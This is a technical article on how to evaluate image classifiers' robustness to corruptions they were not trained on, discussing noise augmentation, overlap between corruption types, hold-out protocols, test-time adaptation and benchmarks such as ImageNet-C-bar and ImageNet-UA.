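The 15 corruption types in this test did not include Gaussian noise, so judged by name, every type was held out for the noise-trained model. Training with noise raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 82.9%, but mCE, with the ordinary model as the reference, only fell from 100 to 98. The error on fog nearly tripled, from 10.0% to 28.1%, and mCE gives such a ratio a lot of weight.

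Yin and colleagues also added single waves of a fixed strength to the test images, one frequency at a time. The ordinary model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise made the model much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest.

The filtered model is the best evidence on the cause, because it was trained without noise and still lost accuracy on fog and contrast. Its losses on those two corruptions are about half as large as the noise-trained model's, but it gained only 7 points on shot noise, compared with 25 for noise training. Relying on broad patterns seems to explain a good part of the harm from noise training and a smaller part of the benefit, although a filter that removed more detail might have given different proportions.

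Yin and colleagues also found that training on low-frequency noise made a model less accurate on fog, which their account did not predict. If frequencies were all that mattered, the training should have helped. As an augmentation, they used "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy on real fog corruption fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the strongest, even though the model became more robust to individual low-frequency waves. They suggest that a model can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much, whereas the low frequencies contain too much of what identifies an object.

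The harm to fog is also avoidable. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added patches of Gaussian noise while training a vision model on unlabelled images, then tested it on 19 corruption types. Average accuracy rose from 39.3% to 44.9%. The four noise types gained 24.5 points on average and the other 15 types 0.6 points, so noise accounts for more than nine tenths of the total gain. Accuracy on fog and contrast still rose by nearly 2 points each, probably because a patch leaves the rest of the image clean. Lopes and colleagues had found that models trained with Patch Gaussian could classify images from their high frequencies alone about as well as ordinary models, while models trained with noise over the whole image did worse.

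### Where the two accounts part

Similarity and frequency lead to the same prediction for most noise corruptions and for glass blur, which looks like noise and mostly damages fine detail. Their predictions differ for motion blur. Motion blur also removes fine detail, so a model that has learned to do without fine detail should do better on it, and the filtered model did. But noise training lowered accuracy on motion blur by 3.6 points. Similarity gives no reason to expect a gain there, because a blurred image looks nothing like a noisy one.

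Fog separates the two explanations in a different way. Similarity implies only that noise training should not help much with fog, so the 18-point drop needs another explanation, such as the shift towards low frequencies. But similarity makes it easier to explain why training on fog noise failed. A frequency spectrum records how strong each wave is but not where its crests fall, so random noise can share fog's spectrum without looking like fog, which lightens the picture and reduces its contrast. MSD would perhaps put the two far apart, though Mintun and colleagues did not test this case.

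The two accounts are compatible, but neither is complete. Mintun and colleagues accept that frequency can affect errors independently of similarity. MSD is better for checking whether a good score comes from overlap with training, while the frequency spectrum is better for guessing which corruptions a model will handle worse after training with an augmentation.

### Flat minima

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) offers a more general theory in which the test corruption hardly matters. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, a measure of its errors. A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters change slightly, and sharp if it rises quickly.

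Their argument starts from the fact that a small change to the input and a small change to the parameters can have the same effect on the output. If **J**<sub>*x*</sub> and **J**<sub>*θ*</sub> are the matrices of the output's derivatives with respect to input and parameters, an input change *δ* and a parameter change Δ are interchangeable, to a first approximation, when **J**<sub>*x*</sub>*δ* = **J**<sub>*θ*</sub>Δ. Suppose an augmentation produces every possible image within some radius of the original. A model with low loss on all of them must then also have low loss for all parameters within a corresponding radius, which makes its minimum flat. The last step is an upper bound on the loss under a shift, which holds with high probability:

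loss on shifted data < training loss on augmented data + ½ Div(*D*, *T*) + a term that shrinks as the covered radius grows

Div(*D*, *T*) measures the difference between the original distribution *D* and the shifted distribution *T*, and does not depend on the augmentation. The bound therefore improves by the same amount for fog as for shot noise, whatever the augmentation, so it cannot explain why noise training helps with shot noise and hurts with fog. The bound can still be correct, since an upper bound can fall while the actual loss rises, but it is a theory of general robustness and explains little about inflated scores.

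Yoo and Yoon tested it by measuring how many augmented images lie close to their originals, in plain pixel distance. The results for CIFAR-100 are mixed:

| Augmentation | Augmented images within distance 0.1 | Average error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 2.0% | 42.6% |
| RandAugment | 0.6% | 46.6% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 35.1% |
| DeepAugment | 0.0% | 62.3% |
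| StyleAugment | 0.0% | 70.9% |

The results fit the theory only partly. The schemes that produce some nearby images all reduce errors, and the two that produce almost none, which both restyle the picture with a neural network, increase them. But PixMix, which mixes other pictures into the image, produces far fewer nearby images than AugMix and does much better. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment produce nearby images about equally often, yet AugMix reduced the error on ImageNet-C by 0.03 points and DeepAugment by 12.7. Pixel distance is also a loose test of the theory's assumption, because a scheme that often left the image unchanged would produce many images that count as nearby without covering the surrounding region.

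Different measures of flatness can disagree. By one of three measures, DeepAugment led to the flattest minimum of any method tested on CIFAR-10, but by another, its minimum was sharper than that of ordinary training.

One of their results again suggests that similarity matters. StyleAugment, which did so badly on corruptions, gave the largest improvement of the five (3.9 points) on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches used to test models on new styles. Changing a photograph's style probably produces something like a painting, however much its pixels differ from the original's.

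### Excluding by name and by likeness

Some evaluations still hold out corruptions that differ from the training corruptions in name but are similar in kind. *BIRD* (2025) transfers robustness from "teacher" models to "students". The teachers train on the standard corruption types, and the students are tested on four others: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Speckle noise and Gaussian blur are similar to corruptions in the teachers' training, which includes Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and four kinds of blur.

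An experiment by Yin and colleagues indicates how easy a held-out test can be when training includes similar corruptions. They trained models on all corruption types but one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on speckle noise was 93.5%, compared with 70.4% after ordinary training, and accuracy on Gaussian blur was 94.5%, compared with 72.7%. Accuracy on unaltered images was 95.5%, so these held-out types had become almost as easy as unaltered images. For fog, which has fewer close relatives in the benchmark, accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. Fog had less room to improve, but accuracy was still about 5 points below that on unaltered images.

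Removing a broad augmentation scheme's obvious matches to the test corruptions may not be enough either. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment before testing it, and it still reached 95.3% accuracy on the contrast corruption, compared with 82.3% for ordinary training. Lopes and colleagues made a similar exclusion and acknowledged that some of the many remaining operations could still be correlated with the test corruptions.

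A better check is to remove everything that resembles the test perturbations from training, train again and compare. Efe and Temizel (2026) did this in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, for a system that inspects products for missing or wrongly combined parts. Their test darkens some images and shrinks the scene in others. They removed brightness changes and shrinking from training, along with related augmentations such as changes of contrast and tone. They report AUROC, the probability that the system gives a faulty product a higher anomaly score than a sound one. Guessing would give 50%.

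| Training | Unaltered images | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| All augmentations | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Without the similar ones | 93.2% | 92.5% |

The similar augmentations added 1.6 points under perturbation and 1.7 points on unaltered images, so they made the system slightly better in general, and its robustness did not depend on them. The perturbations were not trivial, since four existing methods lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points on the same test. Efe and Temizel note that the blur and noise still in training may have helped, and the network's pretraining may have included dark images or small objects. Even so, the system kept most of its high score on perturbed images when the similar augmentations were removed from training.

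## Building a hold-out set of unseen perturbation types

Developers have to choose the perturbation types in a hold-out set as carefully as its photographs, because leaving a corruption out of training by name is not enough. If robustness is a second learning task, as Mintun and colleagues propose, the perturbation types need to be split into training, validation and test sets, as the data for any learning task normally is.

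| | Recognising objects | Coping with perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Photographs that set the model's parameters | Augmentations |
| Validation | Photographs for choosing between versions | Perturbation types for choosing between versions |
| Test | Photographs for the final score | Perturbation types for the final score |

The validation types and the test types should be dissimilar, and only the test types make up the hold-out set.

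Researchers can sometimes skip a separate validation split for photographs because modern image collections are large and varied, but ImageNet-C has too few corruption types to skip a validation split for types. Some studies don't even separate training types from test types. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) counts 18 studies that trained on corruptions, and in 10 of them the test corruptions appeared to match the training ones.

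### ImageNet-C's four extra types

Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra types for tuning, one for each category: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation (stronger or weaker colours).

The four extra types resemble the test types. Speckle noise, like shot noise, is stronger where the picture is brighter, and Gaussian blur looks much like defocus blur. Mintun and colleagues therefore don't expect the four to work well as a validation set. If a developer compares two augmentation schemes and keeps the one that does better on speckle noise, that scheme will very likely do better on ImageNet-C's noises as well. The validation and test scores will then agree, but neither score is much evidence of how the scheme handles perturbations unlike those in either set.

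The four extra types are still useful for choosing settings before a test on other data. For methods that adapt a model during testing, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends choosing every setting on these four types, then keeping those settings for different datasets.

### The overlapping score

Minimal sample distance compares transformations by their effect on a network's features. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) instead measure whether training on one corruption makes a model more robust to another, which is what developers ultimately care about.

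To compare corruptions *a* and *b*, they train three copies of the same network. One copy, *f*<sub>0</sub>, trains only on unaltered images. For *f*<sub>*a*</sub>, half of the images in each training batch have corruption *a*, and for *f*<sub>*b*</sub>, half have corruption *b*. Each model's robustness to a corruption *c* is its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones:

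*R*<sub>*c*</sub>(*f*) = acc<sub>*c*</sub>(*f*) / acc<sub>clean</sub>(*f*)

The overlapping score is then

*O*(*a*, *b*) = max { 0, ½ [ (*R*<sub>*b*</sub>(*f*<sub>*a*</sub>) − *R*<sub>*b*</sub>(*f*<sub>0</sub>)) / (*R*<sub>*b*</sub>(*f*<sub>*b*</sub>) − *R*<sub>*b*</sub>(*f*<sub>0</sub>)) + (*R*<sub>*a*</sub>(*f*<sub>*b*</sub>) − *R*<sub>*a*</sub>(*f*<sub>0</sub>)) / (*R*<sub>*a*</sub>(*f*<sub>*a*</sub>) − *R*<sub>*a*</sub>(*f*<sub>0</sub>)) ] }

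The left-hand fraction is the improvement on *b* from training on *a*, divided by the improvement on *b* from training on *b*. The right-hand fraction is the same with *a* and *b* swapped. A corruption has an overlap of 1 with itself, and two corruptions have an overlap of 0 if training on either gives no improvement on the other.

Take these invented robustness scores:

| | On Gaussian noise | On motion blur |
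|---|---|---|
| Trained on unaltered images | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Trained on motion blur | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Noise training improves robustness to blur by 0.05, while blur training improves it by 0.30, so the left-hand fraction is 0.17. Blur training improves robustness to noise by 0.10, while noise training improves it by 0.40, so the right-hand fraction is 0.25. The overlapping score is their average, 0.21.

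Averaging the two directions can hide transfer that matters when building a hold-out set. If training on noise brought 40% of the possible improvement on blur, but training on blur made a model worse on noise by the same proportion, the score would be 0. Blur would still be a poor held-out type for a model trained on noise, because that training already helps on blur. The fraction for the direction developers use is therefore more useful than the average.

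Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. They trained 30 models with two architectures, which took two weeks on one graphics processor, and the two architectures gave very similar results. The three noises overlapped heavily. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped significantly, so blur is not a fully held-out test for a model trained on noise. The overlap probably varies between types of blur, though, since the noise-trained model in Yin and colleagues' experiments did much better on glass blur but slightly worse on motion blur.

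Laugros and colleagues also looked for corruptions that don't overlap with any of the 15 and found two. "Border" paints over the edges of the picture with a uniform shade, and "obstruction" does the same to a randomly placed square. If the score works, models that do well on ImageNet-C should have no advantage on these two. They tested four such models against an ordinary ResNet-50. Three had higher corruption errors than the ordinary model on both (56 to 60 against 53 on border, and 69 to 72 against 63 on obstruction). The fourth, trained with AugMix, was 3 points better on border and no better on obstruction.

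### Forty corruptions in six categories

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, used the overlapping score to sort 40 candidate corruptions into groups. They represented each corruption as a list of its overlapping scores with all 40 candidates. Two corruptions with similar lists overlap with the same candidates, so they probably belong together. They then grouped the corruptions with K-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into K clusters around K centres.

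The number of clusters is partly a matter of judgement. Adding clusters makes each one more uniform but also starts to separate similar corruptions. Laugros and colleagues increased K until the average correlation between lists in the same cluster passed 0.5, at K = 6. Five of the categories are easy to name: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artifacts such as noise, and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture whose members overlap much less, and it would probably have split further if there had been more candidate corruptions.

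They then checked the categories on 21 other models, which covered many architectures and training methods. For every corruption, they measured how much each model's accuracy dropped on the ImageNet validation images. They then calculated the correlation between the 21 drops in accuracy for each pair of corruptions. The average correlation was 0.67 for corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for corruptions in different ones.

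This is fairly strong evidence, because the categories came from a single small architecture trained on one corruption at a time, and they still described the behaviour of very different models. But a correlation of 0.67 accounts for only about 45% of the variation between models, so a model can handle one blur well and another badly. The 0.10 figure is also an average, so it may hide some pairs of categories that are related. For example, blurs and noises are in different categories here even though they overlap in ImageNet-C.

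It is better to hold out whole categories of perturbation than single types. If training includes defocus blur and Gaussian blur, motion blur is a weak test of unfamiliar perturbations. A benchmark's headings can also separate similar perturbations. ImageNet-C lists brightness under "weather" and contrast under "digital", but Laugros and colleagues group both under lighting. A developer who trained on the digital corruptions and held out the weather ones would therefore have lighting changes in both the training and held-out sets.

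### A protocol

The developers of the bus classifier, who used blur and noise as augmentations, could build a hold-out set as follows.

1. List everything that training covered. This includes the default augmentations, which are easy to forget. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow random cropping, for example, although they note that it overlaps with shifting the image. Mintun and colleagues switched off the colour jittering that is often part of ImageNet training.
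2. Group the candidate types by how they affect models. Overlapping scores are the most direct evidence, but they require a trained model for every type. The six published categories are a cheaper starting point.
3. Reserve whole categories, at least one for validation and another for the final test. Blurs and fine-grained artifacts are out for the bus classifier, and cropping covers part of the spatial category. The developers might use lighting changes for validation and colour distortions for the test.
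4. Match difficulty on a baseline model trained without the extra augmentations. Adjust the severities until the baseline makes about as many errors on the held-out types as on the familiar ones.
5. Check that people can still solve the task. *SwordBench* (2026) omits ImageNet-C's highest severity because the damage often hides the object. People who have not already looked at the original photographs make the best judges.
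6. Fix the choices in advance. Write down the types, severities, baseline and scoring formula before looking at any results for the model under test.
7. Test once, and report the score for each type as well as the average.

Mintun and colleagues followed much of this procedure when they built a benchmark of corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They wrote 30 new corruptions, each at ten severities that left the picture recognisable to a person. A program then assembled 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten corruptions each, accepting only those on which the baseline's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. For each corruption in a candidate benchmark, the program measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption. The final set consisted of the ten corruptions that contributed most to these distances.

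Without the limit on difficulty, the search would probably have selected the most destructive corruptions at their highest severities, because heavily distorted images tend to be far from everything else. Mintun and colleagues also fixed the selection method before they looked at the results for different augmentations, so they could not have picked corruptions to make a particular augmentation look bad. However, one of the ten ImageNet corruptions is the speckled noise whose distance from impulse noise is misleadingly large, so it helps to look at the images as well as the distances.

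### Rotating the held-out category

A result from one held-out category may depend heavily on which category the developers chose. Leave-one-category-out rotation reduces this problem. With five categories, the developers train five models, each on augmentations from four categories, and test each model on the category left out. If the five scores were 80%, 78%, 76%, 74% and 52%, the average would be 72%, but the 52% would be the most useful result, because it shows that training on the other four categories prepares a model poorly for that one.

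This method requires one full training run per category. Mintun and colleagues needed about 20 hours on eight GPUs to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so five runs would take a little over four days on the same hardware. This is manageable for a ResNet-50, but probably not for a very large model.

Rotation evaluates a training method rather than a particular model. If the developers train the final model on all five categories, which is usually sensible, none of the five remains unseen. They will also have used the rotation scores to make decisions. With six categories, they can rotate through five and keep the sixth for a single test at the end.

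### Leaks through tuning and repeated testing

A perturbation type can stop being held out even if no test images enter training. Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2025), in *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models*, select the training images that a model most often gets wrong after small random changes. They apply the 15 standard corruption types and six kinds of adversarial perturbation to these images to find where the model is weakest. They then add the corruption type with the highest error in each category to AugMix and retrain the model.

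This is a reasonable way to improve a model, and the images come from the training set, so the test photographs stay out of training. But after retraining, the training data includes at least one type from every ImageNet-C category, and the developers used results on all 15 types to choose which to add. A later score on any of those types is therefore a perturbed score, even for the types they did not add.

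Repeated testing causes a subtler leak, because the best of many scores is usually partly luck. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally robust to unfamiliar perturbations in general. Their scores on five held-out types will still differ, since each version happens to handle some types better than others. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 20 scores will, on average, overstate that version's general robustness by about 3.7 points.

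The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends tuning only on validation data and using a test set once per project. It also suggests benchmarks whose contents change over time. This makes scores from different years harder to compare, but medical researchers accept a similar limitation because they cannot test two drugs on exactly the same people. Developers could reserve a few perturbation categories and introduce a new one for each major test. This would only partly solve the problem with public benchmarks, where researchers build on methods that scored well in earlier papers.

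### Adaptation at test time

Some methods adjust a model during the test, using the test images without their labels. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak et al., 2020) showed how much this can change a score. Its method needs no further training and uses batch normalization, which many image networks use to rescale internal activations by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A network normally uses the means and variances from its training images. Noise or fog changes the activations, so these statistics no longer fit and the later layers receive inputs on the wrong scale.

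Schneider and colleagues replace the training figures with ones calculated from the corrupted images. When only a few images are available, they mix the two:

*μ* = *N*/(*N* + *n*) · *μ*<sub>train</sub> + *n*/(*N* + *n*) · *μ*<sub>test</sub>

Here *n* is the number of test images, and *N* sets how much weight the training statistics keep. The variance formula has the same form. With *N* = 16, a single test image has a weight of 1/17, and eight images together have a weight of 1/3.

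Adapting an ordinary ResNet-50 to all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity reduced its mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 62.2%. Adapting to only eight images reduced it to 65.0%, and adapting to one image reduced it to 71.4%. Adaptation did not change the network's learned weights, so much of the original error seems to have come from badly scaled activations rather than from a lack of useful features.

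Strictly speaking, a corruption type is no longer held out once a model has adapted to it, but Schneider and colleagues make a good case for reporting adapted scores as well. Many systems encounter the same corruption repeatedly, for example a factory camera with a dirty lens, a hospital scanner with its own peculiarities, or a car in a sandstorm. These systems have plenty of unlabelled images to adapt to, so a test that doesn't allow adaptation underestimates how well they could do. Schneider and colleagues propose reporting three scores: one without adaptation, one after adapting to eight images, and one after adapting to the full set.

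The choice of score can change which model looks best:

| mCE on ImageNet-C | No adaptation | Eight images | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise training | 63.4% | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| AugMix | 65.3% | 55.4% | 51.0% |

The model trained on adversarially chosen noise handles a corruption better without any examples of it, while the AugMix model does better after a few examples. Someone choosing between them needs to know whether the system will have such examples.

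Adaptation depends on receiving many images with the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities together, adaptation reduced the ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) notes that many vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, do not benefit from the technique because they normalize each image separately.

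Adaptation can also reduce accuracy. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) applied the same idea to every corruption type and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Average accuracy rose by 12.2 points, with gains of 25.9 points on noise and 4.6 on weather. Accuracy fell on seven of the 75 combinations of type and severity. These were mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus that the original model already handled with at least 90% accuracy.

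More elaborate adaptation methods have their own settings, and tuning these can leak the test labels. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, note that most papers do not explain how they chose their settings, and that a recent benchmark chose them using the test labels, which nobody has in practice. They tested TENT, which also updates some of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. On CIFAR-100-C, the unadapted model was 53.6% accurate, and TENT reached 60.2% with settings chosen using the test labels. When the settings were instead chosen for the most confident predictions, which requires no labels, accuracy fell to 5.3%. Settings chosen using labels for just 100 test images reached 59.2%.

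Cygert and colleagues also found that three of the seven adaptation methods they compared create altered copies of the test images, and that some of the alterations are the same ones used to generate ImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C. A list of what training covered should therefore include any augmentations the model uses during testing.

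## How much robustness carries over to held-out perturbation types

One direction of the overlapping score, calculated from plain accuracies on the held-out perturbation type, gives a simple measure of how much robustness carries over:

carry-over = (*a*<sub>others</sub> − *a*<sub>base</sub>) / (*a*<sub>own</sub> − *a*<sub>base</sub>)

Here *a*<sub>base</sub> comes from a model trained on no perturbations, *a*<sub>others</sub> from one trained on other types, and *a*<sub>own</sub> from one trained on the held-out type. Unlike the overlapping score, carry-over can be negative, which happens when training on other types does harm. In two controlled experiments on corruptions, carry-over was roughly a tenth and a fifth.

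### One distortion in training, another in the test

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained nine copies of a ResNet-50 to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. They trained one copy on ordinary colour photographs and each of the other eight on photographs with a single type of distortion, such as low contrast, rotation or noise. With 16 categories, random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

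Each specialised network beat human observers on its own distortion wherever human results were available. On other distortions, the specialised networks did slightly better than the ordinary one in a few cases and worse in others. The most striking failure was that a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

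Training on a wider variety of distortions gave little robustness to a distortion that was left out. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on every distortion except one of the two noises. Both networks reached high accuracy on everything in their training, but only 11 to 14% on the missing noise, where a network trained on that noise reached more than 70%. The ordinary network was close to chance (6.25%) on both noises, so the carry-over was at most about 12% of the gain from training on the noise directly, or (14 − 6.25) / (70 − 6.25).

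This seems to conflict with the results of Yin and colleagues, whose models did almost as well on held-out speckle noise as on unaltered images. They probably did well because their training data included shot noise, which is similar. Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise have less in common. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves many pixels intact, so a network can learn to ignore the extreme ones and recognize the image from the rest, but uniform noise leaves none intact. Knowing that two perturbations are both noise is probably not enough to predict whether robustness will carry over from one to the other.

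The effect of longer training can be mistaken for carry-over, so a baseline should train for as long as the model it is compared with. In the same experiment, networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion did better than the single-distortion networks, even on a few distortions that neither group had trained on. But the two-distortion networks had also trained for 200 passes through the data rather than 100. A network trained on uniform noise alone improved with the extra passes too, so Geirhos and colleagues warn that longer training may explain most of the gain.

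The human results suggest that robustness can carry over much better. In 82,880 trials, people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of the 16 categories. They were about as accurate as three standard networks on mild colour changes and more accurate on all the other distortions. They had surely never seen many of these particular distortions, although they had a lifetime's experience of rain and dirty windows.

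### All corruptions but one

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, ran a leave-one-out experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a small network on clean digits, trained it further on 30 of 31 corruptions, and tested it on the one left out. Repeating this for every corruption gave an average held-out accuracy of 91.7%, compared with 90.4% for the network trained only on clean digits. A network trained on all 31 corruptions reached 98.0%. The average held-out gain was therefore 1.3 points, or 17% of the 7.6-point gain from training on all 31.

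The average hides very different results for individual corruptions. These are six of the 15 that Mu and Gilmer selected for their benchmark, MNIST-C:

| Test corruption | Trained on clean digits | Trained on all but this one | Trained on all 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (moving the digit) | 56.3% | 87.4% | 96.9% |
| Edge outlines only | 67.2% | 74.0% | 95.7% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
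| Shot noise | 98.3% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Scaling | 96.0% | 85.4% | 97.5% |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5% | 75.4% | 98.2% |

Robustness carried over completely to fog. About 77% of it carried over to translation, perhaps because the training set still included rotation and shearing, which also move parts of the digit. But accuracy fell by nearly 11 points on scaled digits and by 16 points on digits with an inverted stripe.

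Average accuracy over the 15 benchmark corruptions rose by 1.5 points, but only because of translation. On the other 14, training on the remaining corruptions lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points. Mu and Gilmer concluded that augmentation gave minimal improvement on held-out corruptions. That is a fair summary of the average, but the large losses matter more to a developer because training on 30 varied corruptions did not prevent them.

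MNIST is an easy dataset, and the clean-trained network already had more than 90% accuracy on 13 of the 15 corruptions. There was little room for improvement on most of them, so the averages depend heavily on a few hard corruptions.

### Ten corruptions unlike ImageNet-C

Researchers usually report augmentation results on ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues tested how much of those gains would carry over to different corruptions, using ImageNet-C-bar, a benchmark of the ten corruptions they had selected for being unlike ImageNet-C but equally hard for a baseline model. The corruptions include checkerboards, sparkles, wave patterns, several kinds of noise, and the distortion of a scene viewed through rippling water.

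They tested ResNet-50 models trained with seven augmentation schemes. Two of these are new here: Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints training photographs in the styles of paintings, and ANT, which adds noise that a second network has learned to make as harmful as possible. The last column gives the reduction in error on ImageNet-C-bar divided by the reduction on ImageNet-C, both relative to the baseline.

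| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation (baseline) | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

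Every scheme did worse on the new corruptions, but the size of the drop varied widely. AugMix and Patch Gaussian are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is 4.2 points better on ImageNet-C-bar. Patch Gaussian kept only about an eighth of its gain, which is consistent with its close resemblance to the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C. On the CIFAR-10 version of the two benchmarks, it kept a third of its gain, and its error on one new corruption, a colour fringing effect, was 59.5%, compared with 42.9% for the baseline.

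The kept gains are not carry-over as defined above, because nobody trained a model on the new corruptions to find out what was achievable. The figures for ANT and the two DeepAugment models are also less exact than the others, because their training settings differed from the baseline's.

Mintun and colleagues checked whether the new corruptions are harder for good models in general, even though they are no harder for the baseline. They tested five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. From ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C-bar, these models' errors changed by +1.1, +0.1, −2.3, −2.8 and −3.4 points, so the new corruptions were not consistently harder for them. Patch Gaussian's increase of 7.3 points is well outside this range. AutoAugment's increase of 0.7 points is within it, so it may not be informative about AutoAugment. One of the five models was trained on a huge collection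 of web images, which raises the separate problem that motivated LAION-C.

Similarity doesn't explain all the results. Stylized-ImageNet images look nothing like any corruption in either benchmark, but only a third of the gain from training on them carried over to ImageNet-C-bar. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training mostly helps against corruptions of fine texture, and that ImageNet-C-bar has fewer of those.

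### How far ten types can support an average

AugMix reduced the average error on ImageNet-C-bar by 5.3 points, but the reduction varied greatly between types:

| Corruption type | Baseline error | AugMix error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise sample | 68.6% | 43.2% | 25.4 |
| Single-frequency noise | 79.0% | 67.4% | 11.6 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7% | 76.3% | 8.4 |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8% | 39.2% | 3.6 |
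| Checkerboard | 49.4% | 46.1% | 3.3 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3% | 32.4% | 1.9 |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7% | 76.4% | 0.3 |
| Sparkles | 32.4% | 32.3% | 0.1 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7% | 72.2% | −0.5 |
| Brown noise | 37.5% | 38.8% | −1.3 |

Nearly half of the total reduction comes from blue noise sample, a speckled noise that resembles ImageNet-C's impulse noise. The median reduction is only 2.6 points.

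A confidence interval shows how much the average depends on the choice of types. The ten reductions have a mean of 5.28 and a standard deviation of 8.17, so the standard error is 8.17 / √10 = 2.58. With ten values, the *t* distribution has nine degrees of freedom, and the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26:

5.28 ± 2.26 × 2.58 = −0.6 to 11.1 points

These ten types alone are therefore not quite enough to rule out that AugMix has no average benefit on corruptions of this kind.

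Papers more often report the variation between repeated training runs. Over five runs, each model's average error had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. An interval for AugMix's average improvement calculated from these runs would be about 5.0 to 5.6 points, some 20 times narrower than the interval calculated across corruption types. It estimates only how much AugMix would help on these same ten corruptions if someone trained the models again. More training runs would narrow it further but would not reduce the uncertainty about other corruptions. To reduce that, developers need to test more corruption types. With the same spread between types, they would need roughly 65 to estimate the average improvement to within 2 points.

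The wider interval rests on assumptions that don't really hold:

- It treats the types as random draws from some larger population. In fact, Mintun and colleagues chose them for being unlike ImageNet-C. The interval may be too pessimistic about ordinary unseen corruptions, many of which will be more familiar.
- It treats the types as independent. Sparkles and inverse sparkles are obviously related, as are the two wave patterns, so the ten types probably carry less information than ten independent ones, and the interval should be wider.
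- It assumes that the reductions are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful with one value of 25.4 and a median of 2.6.

The interval roughly indicates how little ten types can establish, and whether it just includes zero matters little. Leaving out blue noise sample lowers the mean to 3.0 and gives an interval of −0.3 to 6.4.

Comparing two augmentation schemes type by type can give a clearer result than comparing either with the baseline. AugMix's advantage over Patch Gaussian averages 4.2 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 8.0 under the same assumptions. The interval is this narrow because the same types tend to be hard for both schemes.

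### Unseen adversarial perturbations

Adversarial perturbations raise the same question. In adversarial training, developers alter the training images using an attack, a method for finding such perturbations. They then usually test the model against the same attack.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six held-out attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. They expect developers to train only on other attacks, most commonly L∞ and L2, which are named after two ways of measuring the size of a change to an image.

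For an attack *A* at six strengths *ε*<sub>1</sub> to *ε*<sub>6</sub>, their score for a model is

UAR(*A*) = 100 × Σ<sub>*k*</sub> accuracy(*A*, *ε*<sub>*k*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> ATA(*A*, *ε*<sub>*k*</sub>)

ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against *A* itself achieved, with a fixed network design. A score of 100 therefore means that the model withstands the attack as well as one trained for it. The average over the six held-out attacks is the mUAR. Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, including these:

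| Training attack and strength | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ | mUAR, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
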